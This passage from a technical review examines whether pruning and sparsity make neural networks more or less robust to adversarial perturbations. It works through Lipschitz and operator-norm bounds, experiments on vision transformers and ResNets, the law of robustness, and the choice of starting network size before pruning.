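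$$\mathbb{E}[L_k] \le c\,\big(1 - \eta(\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_{d-1})\big), \qquad c = \|w_{\hat y} - w_k\|_2 \prod_{j} \|W_j\|_F$$

where $w_{\hat y}$ and $w_k$ are the final-layer weights of the two classes, $W_j$ are the unpruned weight matrices, and $\|W\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The function $\eta$ grows with every $\alpha_j$, so the bound falls as the masks get sparser. Guo and colleagues infer that an appropriately higher sparsity makes an overparameterised network more robust.

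This goes well beyond the theorem, because real pruning rarely satisfies its assumptions. Practical masks are not random, and magnitude pruning keeps the weights that make the bound large. Dropping the two smallest weights from the earlier example, (0.9, −0.05, 0.4, 0.02), lowers the Frobenius norm by only 0.15%, from 0.986 to 0.985. A random mask that keeps each weight half the time halves the squared norm on average, which corresponds to a norm of about 0.70.

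The theorem also assumes that the remaining weights stay fixed, but in practice they are usually trained further. If the two remaining weights grew by 0.15%, the norm would return to its original value.

Even where the assumptions hold, the guaranteed improvement is tiny. In the proof, the factor $1-\eta$ comes from the chance that pruning switches off every neuron in the last hidden layer. The network's output is then constant around $x$, which makes its Lipschitz constant zero but also makes the network useless as a classifier. If 300 active neurons feed into a layer and pruning removes 90% of the connections at random, the probability that a given neuron loses all its inputs is $0.9^{300}$, about 2 in 100 trillion, and $\eta$ depends on this happening to every neuron in the layer at once.

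Removing a weight can lower an upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant while raising the constant itself. For example, a network may have one input and two hidden neurons, both computing ReLU($x$), and an output layer that multiplies their results by 1 and −0.9 and adds them. For positive inputs the two terms nearly cancel, and the slope is 0.1. Cutting the connection from the input to the second neuron removes the cancellation and raises the slope to 1, which makes the network ten times as sensitive. The bound given by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms nevertheless falls from 1.90 to 1.35.

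Ayle and colleagues estimated Lipschitz constants for their CIFAR-10 networks and found little sign of the predicted decrease. The dense ResNet18 had an estimated constant of $7.27 \times 10^{18}$, and most of the pruned versions had higher estimates. The theorem doesn't cover masks chosen by score or weights that keep training, so these results don't refute it, but they count against using it to explain why pruned networks might be robust.

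However, their estimates are poor evidence that the pruned networks were less robust. With a constant of $7.27 \times 10^{18}$ and a lead of 10 between the raw outputs, the guaranteed ℓ2 radius is about $10^{-18}$, while changing one pixel value by one brightness level is a change of 0.004. Even a constant a million times smaller would give no usable guarantee. The dense network's constant is equivalent to a factor of 11 for each of 18 layers, and increasing each factor by 10% would multiply the constant by 5.6. Scaling up a network's outputs also increases the constant proportionally without changing the network's decisions, so comparing two networks requires dividing each one's constant by its typical lead.

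Wang, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity*, start from a similar bound, the product of the layers' weight norms, and draw two conclusions. The first is that fewer non-zero weights give a smaller bound. They reach it by setting the norm's order to $p = 0$, which turns the norm into a count of non-zero weights, but their theorem requires $1/p + 1/q = 1$ with $q$ equal to 1 or 2, which allows only $p = \infty$ and $p = 2$. The second conclusion, that weights closer to zero give a smaller bound, does follow, but it concerns the size of the weights, so a dense network with small weights benefits just as much as a sparse one.

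### Where the remaining weight sits

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, give a reason why a network that is easy to prune might be more sensitive to input changes. They look at each layer's operator norm, the most the layer can stretch a change in its input. For ℓ∞ changes, this is the largest row sum of absolute weights, where each row holds one neuron's incoming weights. For ℓ2 changes, it is the largest singular value of the weight matrix.

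The operator norm depends on how the weights are arranged as well as on their total size. These three 4×4 matrices have the same Frobenius norm:

| Matrix | Sparsity | Frobenius norm | Largest row sum (ℓ∞) | Largest singular value (ℓ2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every entry 0.5 | 0% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ones in the first row, zeros elsewhere | 75% | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere | 75% | 2 | 1 | 1 |

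If an attacker shifts each of the four inputs by 0.1, the largest shift in any output is 0.2 for the first matrix, 0.4 for the second and 0.1 for the third. The shifts for the second and third matrices differ by a factor of four, even though the two have equal sparsity and equal Frobenius norm. The second matrix, with its single full row, suits structured pruning because the other three neurons can be removed.

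Barsbey and colleagues' theorem expresses this as a bound. In the simplest case, $k$ of a layer's $h$ rows share all the weight equally, and each of those rows has $r$ non-zero entries. Their bound for ℓ∞ then becomes

$$\|W\|_\infty \le \frac{\sqrt{h\,r}}{k}\,\|W\|_F$$

Concentrating the weight in fewer rows makes $k$ smaller and raises the bound, while scattering zeros within the rows makes $r$ smaller and lowers it. For the three matrices the bound is 2, 8 and 1, which is exact for the first and third and twice the true value for the second. The ℓ2 version replaces rows with singular values. Barsbey and colleagues also prove a lower bound: a matrix with only $k$ non-zero singular values has a largest singular value of at least $\|W\|_F/\sqrt{k}$. Within one layer at a fixed Frobenius norm, concentrating the weight in few enough singular values therefore forces the operator norm to be large.

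A sensitive layer does not necessarily make the whole network sensitive, because the change it amplifies might come out in a direction that has little effect on the next layer's output. Barsbey and colleagues therefore multiply the layer bounds by alignment factors of at most 1. They tested the resulting bound on a small digit classifier whose layers they restricted to various ranks. It had a correlation of 0.947 with the measured gap between adversarial and clean loss, but was about ten times too high.

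An experiment compared two networks with 400 hidden neurons, trained on CIFAR-10, to check whether attacks exploit the dominant directions. One network had a penalty on the sum of its singular values, which concentrates the weight in a few of them. Attacks on the ordinary network spread across all 20 leading directions, while attacks on the penalised one focused on a few. In an example with a single image, PGD had settled on the strongest direction by its sixth step, but an attack with access only to the network's outputs took about 200 steps.

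Concentrating the weights also made the networks vulnerable to universal perturbations, single changes that work on many images. Raising the Frobenius norm without concentrating the weights made ordinary attacks more effective but did not create this vulnerability. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, since larger weights alone would not create a direction that is dangerous for every image.

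The clearest numbers come from two vision transformers, ViT and Swin, which Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned with a penalty that pushes whole rows of weights towards zero. They attacked both models with AutoAttack's self-adjusting version of PGD. Their default perturbation budget for fine-tuned networks is 2/255, a quarter of the usual one.

| Penalty strength | ViT on CIFAR-10: clean | ViT: robust | Swin on house numbers: clean | Swin: robust |
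|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | 38.3% | 88.9% | 38.4% |
| 0.001 | 92.6% | 36.2% | 87.7% | 36.0% |
| 0.005 | 92.1% | 36.9% | 88.7% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 89.3% | 21.9% | 88.0% | 32.6% |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 12.3% | 88.1% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.9% | 11.1% | 87.5% | 8.3% |

The Swin network lost 30 points of robust accuracy but less than two points of clean accuracy, so clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the damage. In networks without adversarial training, the effect was visible only at the smaller budget. One such ViT had a robust accuracy of 11.1% at 2/255 and 0.0% at 8/255. When attacked images made up half of each training batch, these figures were 51.0% and 17.9%.

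Robust accuracy was higher overall with adversarial training, but concentrating the weights still reduced it by about the same proportion as without adversarial training. These networks were trained with attacked images making up half of each batch and tested at the full 8/255. The pattern also held for convolutional networks, and ResNet18 gave similar results when tested with the complete AutoAttack.

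Most of these experiments compare networks that are easy to prune, but before any pruning. When Barsbey and colleagues removed filters from adversarially trained ResNet18s, the penalised network never matched the robust or clean accuracy that the ordinary one had before pruning. As they removed more filters, though, the ordinary network deteriorated faster, and the penalised one was considerably better at high sparsity. When they fine-tuned the networks after pruning, robust accuracy declined much faster than clean accuracy, even when the fine-tuning used attacked images.

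In some convolutional networks, a weak penalty slightly raised robustness before a stronger one reduced it. With the standard form of the penalty, part of that gain probably came from smaller weights overall. A penalty on individual weights, which encourages scattered zeros, could offset the damage from row concentration under ℓ∞ attack, as the $r$ in the bound suggests, but it did not offset the damage from concentrated singular values under ℓ2 attack. Guo and colleagues' linear result has the same asymmetry.

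Barsbey and colleagues tested some remedies. The first limits how much of each layer's total weight pruning may remove, and prunes as many filters as that limit allows, instead of the same share from every layer. The second evens out the filters that remain by penalising differences in size among the largest 5% of each layer's filters during training. Suppose the row sums in one layer are 10, 2, 1 and 1, and in another 6, 6, 1 and 1. Keeping the two largest rows preserves 12 of 14 units in either case, but the operator norm is 10 in the first layer and 6 in the second. The two measures together improved clean and robust accuracy after pruning. A separate penalty on the alignment between consecutive layers also helped, but required some extra computation. They doubt that any of these measures can remove the danger completely, and suggest combining moderate pruning with other kinds of compression,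 such as storing weights at lower precision.

Some existing methods may already control operator norms without being designed to. Barsbey and colleagues found that ResNet18s pruned with either HARP or grouped kernel pruning, another structured method, had lower ℓ∞ operator norms than their baselines. Adversarial training cannot be the whole explanation, because grouped kernel pruning doesn't use it.

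### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate is a proof that no attack within the budget can do more than a stated amount of damage. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, derived one for reinforcement learning, in which a network called a policy chooses actions to collect rewards over time. Their attacker shifts what the policy observes by at most $\varepsilon$, while the real situation stays the same. The reward that the policy can lose in this way is at most

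$$A\,c\,\tilde L\,\varepsilon, \qquad \tilde L = \prod_\ell L_{\sigma_\ell} \prod_\ell \min\left\{\|W_\ell\|_F,\; \sqrt{\|W_\ell\|_1\,\|W_\ell\|_\infty}\right\}$$

where $L_{\sigma_\ell}$ are the Lipschitz constants of the activation functions and $\|W\|_1$ is the largest column sum of absolute weights. The constant $A$ depends on the rewards and on how much future rewards count, and $c$ on the type of policy. The result covers feedforward networks that either choose among a fixed set of actions by softmax or draw an action from a bell curve of fixed width.

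Setting a weight to zero cannot increase any of the norms in $\tilde L$, so it cannot increase the bound. The title claims more than this. The two-neuron network above shows that removing a weight can make the output ten times as sensitive while lowering the network's norms, and the theorem does not rule this out for a policy. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose and that the result applies only to fixed weights, since further training may enlarge them.

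How loose the certificate is depends partly on $A = 2\,[1 + \beta/(1-\beta)^2]\,R_{\max}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in one step and $\beta$ is the discount factor, the weight of the next step's reward relative to the current one. When $\beta$ is 0.99, a common choice, $A$ is about 19,800 times $R_{\max}$. But the total discounted rewards of two policies can differ by at most 200 times $R_{\max}$, so the certificate is informative only if $c\tilde L\varepsilon$ is below about 1%.

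A smaller loss under attack also helps little if the policy performed poorly to begin with. A policy with every weight removed is immune to the attacker because it ignores its observations. Pedley and colleagues account for this in a second bound, which adds the performance lost through pruning. In their simulations, a hopping robot's robustness improved until about 40% sparsity, while a two-legged walker's rose at first and collapsed beyond 50%. At the best sparsity levels, reward under attack was 1.1 to 1.6 times that of the dense policy, even though the dense policy had also trained with a robustness penalty. These gains were measured against four kinds of attack, but the theorem alone would not have predicted the sparsity at which they stop.

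Certifying a classifier requires proving that the predicted class keeps the highest score, so a lower Lipschitz bound is not enough. *Can pruning improve certified robustness of neural networks?* (Li, Chen et al., 2023) examines this case. Suppose pruning lowers the bound from 10 to 6 and the lead of the correct class from 2 to 0.9. The certified radius, which here is the lead divided by the bound, then shrinks from 0.20 to 0.15. A certificate can also improve without any change in the true distance to the nearest misclassified input, because verification programs approximate ReLU neurons that might be either on or off within the perturbation budget. A pruned network with fewer such neurons is easier to verify. Certified accuracy can therefore rise after pruning while accuracy under the strongest known attack stays the same or falls.

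### Adversarial training and sparse gradients

Training a network for robustness can also produce sparsity. Researchers had noticed that adversarially trained image networks have sparse input gradients, meaning the output responds to relatively few pixels. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical explanation in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*.

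An ℓ∞ attacker can change a linear classifier's weighted sum by up to $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ (the first formula of this section), so training against that attacker penalises $\|w\|_1$. The weights (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have the same Euclidean length, but their absolute sums are 1 and 1.42. Adversarial training would therefore favour the first, which is sparser, if both fit the data equally well. Under ℓ2 attack the penalty is $\|w\|_2$, which is the same for both.

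Lunk and colleagues extend this to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and two classes. They let the number of training examples and neurons grow without limit while the attack budget and the penalty on large weights shrink to zero at matching rates. The trained networks then approach a classifier that has the lowest possible error and, among all such classifiers, minimises

$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1\,d\mu(x) + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}$$

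The first term is the average ℓ1 norm of the input gradient. The second measures the complexity of the function, and $\alpha$ is the limiting ratio of the weight penalty to the attack budget. The proof concerns an objective that is identical to adversarial training only for certain losses. Lunk and colleagues call the two loosely equivalent in general, and found that they gave very similar results in tests on CIFAR-10.

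Sparse weights and sparse input gradients are the same thing in a linear classifier, but a network with hidden layers can have one without the other. If each pixel feeds 300 hidden neurons and 90% of those connections are removed at random, almost every pixel still has about 30 routes to the output. Conversely, a network with no zero weights can have a zero gradient for a pixel if the effects of that pixel's routes cancel out. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that pruning an ordinary network will have the effect of adversarial training.

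### Which results can hold together

Most of these theorems are compatible because they describe different stages of pruning and retraining. Setting three rows to zero in a 4×4 matrix whose entries are all 0.5 leaves the largest row sum at 2 and lowers the Frobenius norm from 2 to 1. No bound increases, which is consistent with Guo and colleagues and with Pedley and colleagues. If retraining then doubles the surviving weights to make up for the lost signal, the Frobenius norm returns to 2 but the largest row sum rises to 4, so the layer is twice as sensitive to ℓ∞ changes as the dense original. This is the case Barsbey and colleagues describe. If pruning had instead kept only the diagonal entries and retraining had doubled them, the largest row sum would be 1 at the same 75% sparsity.

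The transformer results contradict the general claim that sparsity makes networks more robust. The opposite claim also fails, because scattered zeros offset some of the damage in Barsbey and colleagues' own experiments. On this evidence, theory favours unstructured over structured pruning for ℓ∞ robustness but gives no comparable reason to expect a benefit under ℓ2. It does not predict the outcome of any particular pruning run, which depends on retraining.

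The largest row sum and largest singular value of each layer are easy to measure. Comparing them in the dense network, after pruning, and again after retraining would show whether the surviving weights have regrown into a few dominant rows or directions. Output scale also affects these norms, so they should be compared with the typical margin by which the correct class's score leads the others. A sharp rise relative to that margin is a reason to run a strong attack before going further, but the attack is still needed if the norms stay flat. The norms also cannot show whether a smaller network still has enough weights to fit its training data smoothly, which is the subject of a separate result, the law of robustness.

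## How large the starting network should be

Someone who plans to prune must first decide how large the dense network should be. If the deployed network is limited to 10 million weights, they can train a network of that size directly, or train one with 40 million weights, or many more, and prune it. The choice matters more with adversarial training, because very small networks can fail at it completely and very large ones can become less stable and overfit.

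### Why small networks fail

Mądry and colleagues used handwritten digits to test the effect of network size. They started with a tiny convolutional network (two filters in the first layer, four in the second) and kept doubling it. Small networks could learn to classify clean digits, but when trained against PGD they gave every image the same label.

Adversarial training may need a much more complicated boundary between classes than ordinary training, because the boundary has to separate every altered version of the training images within the attack budget, not just the original images. If a small network can't produce such a boundary, it may reach its lowest loss by ignoring the image and giving all ten classes equal probability. This gives a loss of about 2.3 under any attack, while a network that attacks can reliably fool may have a far higher loss.

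Mądry and colleagues also found that larger networks resisted one-step attacks better even without adversarial training. That benefit may appear only because the attacks were weak. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found the same trend for attacks that follow the gradient of the loss, but no improvement against the C&W attack.

*Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) goes further and calls surplus capacity a liability, pointing out that Mądry and colleagues' networks left some of their capacity unused. Pruning could remove capacity that is unused at the end of training, but that doesn't mean training would have succeeded without it.

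### Pruning a large network or training a small one

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) made the most direct comparison in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?* They multiplied the width of every layer by 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 and trained each size adversarially from scratch. They also pruned the wider networks to the smaller widths while continuing adversarial training. They removed whole filters, and the same share from each layer, so a pruned network had the same shape as the small network trained from scratch.

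The table gives robust accuracy under PGD, with a perturbation budget of 0.3 for digits and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The width-16 ResNet is an ordinary ResNet18.

| Task and final width | From scratch | Pruned from 2× the width | From 4× | From 8× | From 16× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1 | 11.35% | 11.35% | 89.41% | 92.16% | 87.79% |
| Digits, 2 | 11.35% | 91.77% | 93.93% | 89.95% | |
| Digits, 4 | 91.38% | 94.27% | 94.77% | | |
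| CIFAR-10 ResNet, 1 | 34.40% | 37.90% | 37.78% | 38.01% | 37.99% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, 2 | 42.45% | 43.14% | 43.17% | 42.86% | |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, 4 | 44.99% | 45.49% | 47.19% | | |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, 8 | 47.28% | 48.00% | | | |

The largest gains occur only where training from scratch collapsed. A network that labels every test digit "1" scores 11.35%. Wherever training from scratch worked, the best pruned network was only 0.7 to 3.6 percentage points more robust. Ye and colleagues used loss on the test images to choose which version of each network to report, so the smallest of these differences are too small to be evidence of a benefit.

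Much larger parent networks rarely gave much better results. For the narrowest ResNet, a parent of twice the width gave 37.90%, and one of 16 times the width, with roughly 256 times the weights, gave 37.99%. For the narrowest digit classifier, the widest parent was worse than two smaller ones. But the parent has to be large enough to go through adversarial training without collapsing. The digit classifier of width 2 collapsed, and pruning it to width 1 couldn't repair it.

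None of the pruned ResNets matched its parent's robust accuracy, although a few pruned digit classifiers slightly exceeded theirs. On CIFAR-10, pruning the ResNet was a better way to get a small robust network, but it did not increase robustness.

Unlucky random starting weights do not explain the collapse. Ye and colleagues trained the narrowest digit classifier with seven initialisation methods and several optimisers, running each combination ten times. Only two combinations avoided the collapse, each in one run out of ten, and both of those runs produced a network much less accurate than the pruned one.

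### Winning tickets under adversarial training

The lottery ticket hypothesis suggests training the small network alone with starting weights taken from the large one, which would require less computation. Ye and colleagues tested this on digits, using adversarial training. At widths 1 and 2, six of the seven attempts collapsed to 11.35% accuracy. The exception, a network of width 2 with starting weights from one of width 8, reached 90.19%.

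They conclude in their abstract that small networks trained this way cannot be both robust and accurate, but their results at larger widths are better than that. A network of width 4 that started with weights from one of width 8 reached 94.66%, compared with 94.27% for pruning the same parent and 91.38% for training from scratch. At width 8, inherited weights did as well as pruning. On this small task, inherited weights worked well for networks that could be trained adversarially without them, but seldom made training succeed for networks that could not.

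This test also differs from Frankle and Carbin's because its small networks were complete networks with narrower layers. An unstructured mask keeps the layers at their original width and might preserve more of what made the starting weights useful.

### The law of robustness

The narrowest digit classifier reached 92% after pruning, so its architecture was large enough to represent a fairly robust classifier, but training from scratch failed to find suitable weights. A separate question is how few weights could be enough in principle, whatever the training method.

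Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a limit for networks that fit noisy training data very closely. Let $n$ be the number of training examples, $d$ the number of input dimensions, $p$ the number of weights, and $\sigma^2$ the noise level, meaning the part of the labels' variance that no function of the input can predict. If the average squared training error is at most $\sigma^2 - \Delta$, then with high probability

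$$\text{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

where $\text{Lip}(f)$ is the network's ℓ2 Lipschitz constant and $\gtrsim$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. With inputs scaled to a length of about 1, roughly $n$ weights are enough to fit the data, but fitting it smoothly takes roughly $nd$.

The proof assumes isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions, under which a smooth function has nearly the same value on almost all inputs. A fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$ therefore matches $n$ random labels with probability at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. The probability that at least one function in a family of $N$ matches is at most $N$ times this bound, so a match is likely only if $\log N$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. For the functions that a network with $p$ weights can represent, $\log N$ is about $p$, apart from logarithmic factors, and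 solving for $L$ gives the bound. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a version for data without isoperimetry.

Bubeck and Sellke apply the law to the 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, but the images vary in far fewer independent ways, so Bubeck and Sellke assume an effective dimension between 15 and 150. The law then implies that a network needs about 1 to 10 million weights. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 weights and reached 95% at around 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative, and the jump came at fewer weights than the law suggests.

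The law also applies to pruned networks. If at most $s$ of the $p$ weights are non-zero, the bound uses $s$ times a logarithmic factor that includes $\log p$ in place of $p$. Ignoring the logarithms, 90% sparsity raises the minimum Lipschitz constant by a factor of about $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$. The original network's size affects the bound only through $\log p$, so a pruned network faces nearly the same limit as a small dense network with $s$ weights. Bubeck and Sellke draw the same conclusion about distillation, in which a small network learns to copy a large one.

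The law therefore can't explain why pruning beat training from scratch in Ye and colleagues' experiments. It also doesn't predict that pruning a particular network will make it less robust, since that network may be far above the limit both before and after pruning. The law applies to the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant over all inputs and to the fit on training data, whereas robust accuracy depends on how the network behaves near test images, usually under ℓ∞ attack.

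*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) rederives the law with explicit constants and extends it to other settings, including networks with several outputs. The dependence on $nd/p$ is unchanged, but the constants show that the theorem is far from practical use. The baseline version requires $n\Delta^2 \ge 4096\,\log(16/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. With 50,000 training images and $\delta = 0.05$, $\Delta$ must be at least 0.69. In a two-class task with labels of −1 and 1, noise of that size means that at least 22% of the labels are wrong. The law shows how the required size grows with the data, but it can't be used to calculate how many weights a network needs for CIFAR-10.

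### When extra width and depth hurt

A test image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly and no attack within the budget changes the prediction. In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) measured these two conditions separately. They define perturbation stability as the share of images whose prediction no attack changes, whether or not that prediction is correct.

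Adversarial training balances the two conditions through a parameter $\lambda$:

$$\min_w \;\mathbb{E}\Big[L(w,x,y) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big(L(w,x+\delta,y) - L(w,x,y)\big)\Big]$$

The first term rewards accuracy on clean images, and the second penalises any increase in loss that an attacker can cause. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives Mądry and colleagues' version. Wu and colleagues trained WideResNets, a family of image classifiers with adjustable width, on CIFAR-10 using a close variant of this objective. With $\lambda$ fixed, wider networks had higher clean accuracy but steadily lower stability. The network was slightly more robust at five times the basic width than at ten times.

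Researchers often choose $\lambda$ on a small network to save time and then reuse it on a large one. Wu and colleagues show that this can make the large network perform worse than it could, and they recommend a larger $\lambda$ for wider networks. The same problem could distort a comparison of parent sizes before pruning. If every parent trains with the same $\lambda$, the widest may do worse because of $\lambda$ rather than its size.

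Robustness also depends on where the extra capacity is added. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) varied the number of blocks in each of a WideResNet's three stages, which are groups of similar blocks of layers. Each stage had 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks, and they adversarially trained all 125 combinations on CIFAR-10. Some networks with 20 million weights were more robust under PGD than networks with over 80 million. Among networks with about 20 million weights, robust accuracy varied by about six percentage points.

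The five most robust networks all had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The best had 9, 7 and 1 blocks in its three stages and about half the weights of the standard 5, 5 and 5 design, which ranked 45th. Narrowing the last stage to 40% of its width worked about as well, giving roughly 54% robust accuracy with 17 million weights. Removing blocks from either of the first two stages reduced robustness. *RobArch* (2023) found a similar pattern in four-stage networks, where the best depths were 5, 8, 13 and 1.

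Total size is a poor guide here because most of the weights are in the last stage, where Huang and colleagues found extra capacity least useful. The number of filters doubles at each new stage, from 160 to 320 to 640, so a typical layer has about four times as many weights as one in the previous stage. If the stages are equally deep, the last has about three quarters of the weights. If Huang and colleagues' finding also applies to pruning, removing the same share of weights from every layer takes too much from the early stages.

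Huang and colleagues explain why size is harmful by showing that an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant grows with width and depth. The bound assumes random weights, so it is weaker evidence than the results from the 125 trained networks.

### Robust overfitting

Large networks also suffer from robust overfitting late in adversarial training, when robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on test images. In a typical case from *Sparsity Winning Twice* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a dense ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 51.10% at its best point, chosen on separate validation images, but only 43.61% after 200 passes through the data. Clean accuracy rose from 81.15% to 83.38% over the same period, so tracking it alone would not have revealed the problem.

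Wu and colleagues found that the decline came mainly from falling stability. The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the version of the network with the best robust accuracy on validation images. Bubeck and Sellke note that their law applies only to networks that have begun to fit the noise, so stopping before that point also avoids the law's conclusion.

Whether pruning appears to help depends on whether the dense network was stopped early. A sparse network that ends training at 47% does better than the dense network that ended at 43.61%, but worse than the same dense network stopped early at 51.10%.

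### Adversarial training with a sparse network

Chen and colleagues use sparsity itself against overfitting, on the reasoning that a network with fewer weights is less able to memorise attacked training images. They propose two methods. Robust Bird looks for a fixed mask early in training:

1. Train the dense network in the ordinary way, without attacks. After each pass through the data, record the mask that magnitude pruning would produce at the target sparsity.
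2. Stop when the mask has nearly settled, meaning that the recorded differences between successive masks have all fallen below a threshold.
3. Reset the remaining weights to their starting values and train the subnetwork adversarially with that mask.

A Robust Bird subnetwork is therefore a lottery ticket trained against attacks. Surprisingly, ordinary training gave better masks than adversarial training, raising robust accuracy by up to 1.27 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

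Flying Bird starts adversarial training with a random mask at the target sparsity, so it never trains the dense network. Every 2,000 steps, it removes the smallest active weights and activates an equal number of others that, based on their gradients, should reduce the loss most. The new weights start at zero. The share of weights replaced starts at 50% and shrinks as training continues. A variant, Flying Bird+, also changes the sparsity. It prunes more when the gap between training and held-out performance keeps growing, and regrows more when the validation loss stops improving.

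The table shows results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 at 90% sparsity, under PGD at 8/255. The gap is robust accuracy on training images minus robust accuracy on test images. "Layer quotas" means a random mask with a separate, precalculated sparsity for each layer.

| Network | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Gap (points) | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 51.10% | 43.61% | 38.82 | 100% |
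| Small dense, same number of weights | 46.81% | 45.48% | 13.86 | 3% |
| Random mask | 47.09% | 44.97% | 15.11 | 10% |
| Random mask with layer quotas | 49.74% | 48.05% | 15.95 | 18% |
| Robust Bird | 49.09% | 46.56% | 16.62 | 17% |
| Flying Bird | 50.97% | 48.10% | 20.07 | 18% |
| Flying Bird+ | 50.88% | 49.27% | 15.16 | 9% |

The smaller gap is less impressive than it looks. Flying Bird+ reduced it by 23.66 points but raised final test accuracy by only 5.66, so at least 18 points of the reduction came from doing worse on the training images. The small dense network had the smallest gap of all and the lowest best robust accuracy. Against a dense network with early stopping, the largest gain in robust accuracy at either sparsity tested on this task was 0.6 points, for Flying Bird+ at 80%, which amounts to a tie. (These are PGD results, and AutoAttack scores for both methods are several points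 lower.)

Sparse training preserved almost all of the dense network's best robustness with a tenth of its weights, while the small dense network fell four points short. Choosing which weights to keep at random was hardly better than using a small dense network. Much of the improvement came from distributing the weights well between layers, since a random mask with layer quotas beat Robust Bird's carefully chosen one. The mask with quotas also required nearly twice the computation of the plain random mask at equal sparsity, which suggests that it kept more weights in the early layers, where each filter runs over more positions in the image. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that early layers need the capacity most.

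The largest reported reduction in the gap was on CIFAR-100, where Flying Bird+, starting at 80% sparsity, lowered it from 54.56 to 20.12 points with about 87% less training computation. Best robust accuracy was about the same, at 26.66% compared with 26.93% for the dense network. The benefits also depend on the architecture. On VGG-16, an older image classifier, Robust Bird lost slightly more robust accuracy late in training than the dense network on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

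The savings are counts of arithmetic operations that leave out every zero, so with these unstructured masks ordinary hardware would achieve little of them.

### Choosing a size

These results support starting with a network larger than the one to be deployed, but not with the largest one available. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, a starting network two to four times as wide as the final one usually gave most of the benefit. A network that wide has roughly 4 to 16 times as many weights, so for a final network of 2.5 million weights, the starting network would have 10 to 40 million. A short adversarial training run is enough to rule out a starting network that collapses to predicting a single label for every input.

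If training a dense parent of that size takes too much compute, Flying Bird can use a large network's layout without training all its weights at once. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it was also more robust at 90% sparsity than a network pruned once after full dense training, which reached 49.31%. That advantage matters most on hardware that can exploit scattered zeros. On other hardware, the evidence better supports pruning whole filters from a moderately larger parent, with $\lambda$ tuned for that parent and early stopping used for every network in the comparison.

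## Pruning an ordinarily trained network

Adversarial training takes far more computation than ordinary training and usually lowers clean accuracy, so many networks are trained without it. If pruning alone made these networks more robust, it would be a defence that needs little computation. Early experiments with simple attacks suggested that pruning does improve robustness. In most experiments with stronger attacks, removing half to three quarters of the weights changes robustness very little, and removing much more lowers robustness before clean accuracy falls.

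### How standard methods choose weights

The standard pruning criteria do not take adversarial attacks into account. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes with the weights.

- SNIP scores each weight by $|w_i\,g_i|$, roughly the change in loss from setting that weight to zero, and keeps the highest scores.
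- CroPit scores each weight by $|w_i\,(Hg)_i|$. Removing a weight changes the squared length of the gradient by about $-2\,w_i\,(Hg)_i$, so CroPit keeps the weights that training depends on most.
- GraSP starts from the same product but tries to make the gradient larger, so that the pruned network learns faster.
- Magnitude pruning with rewinding is the lottery ticket procedure, with the remaining weights reset to their values from early in training.

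SNIP and magnitude pruning can rank the same two weights in opposite order. A weight of 0.9 with a gradient of 0.01 has a SNIP score of 0.009, while a weight of 0.05 with a gradient of 0.5 has a score of 0.025. SNIP would remove the first weight, while magnitude pruning would remove the second.

### Moderate and extreme sparsity

Guo and colleagues tested their theory on two small digit classifiers, LeNet-300-100 and LeNet-5, and two deeper CIFAR-10 classifiers with about 93% clean accuracy. They trained ten copies of each, then repeatedly removed the smallest third of the remaining weights and retrained. They used FGSM and a randomised variant for ℓ∞ attacks, and DeepFool and C&W for ℓ2 attacks.

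All four networks became more robust under both norms as sparsity rose up to a threshold, beyond which robustness fell. The ℓ2 gain was unexpected because the linear classifiers in the same study had shown none.

Robustness sometimes dropped sharply while clean accuracy was still intact. To look at extreme sparsity, Guo and colleagues also downloaded two heavily pruned digit classifiers along with their dense originals:

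| Network | Sparsity | Accuracy under FGSM | Average ℓ2 change needed by DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 0% | 26.6% | 1.39 |
| LeNet-300-100 | 98.2% | 38.2% | 1.11 |
| LeNet-5 | 0% | 78.9% | 2.72 |
| LeNet-5 | 99.1% | 67.9% | 1.74 |

DeepFool could fool LeNet-300-100 with a smaller change after pruning, although the pruned network would appear more robust if tested only with FGSM.

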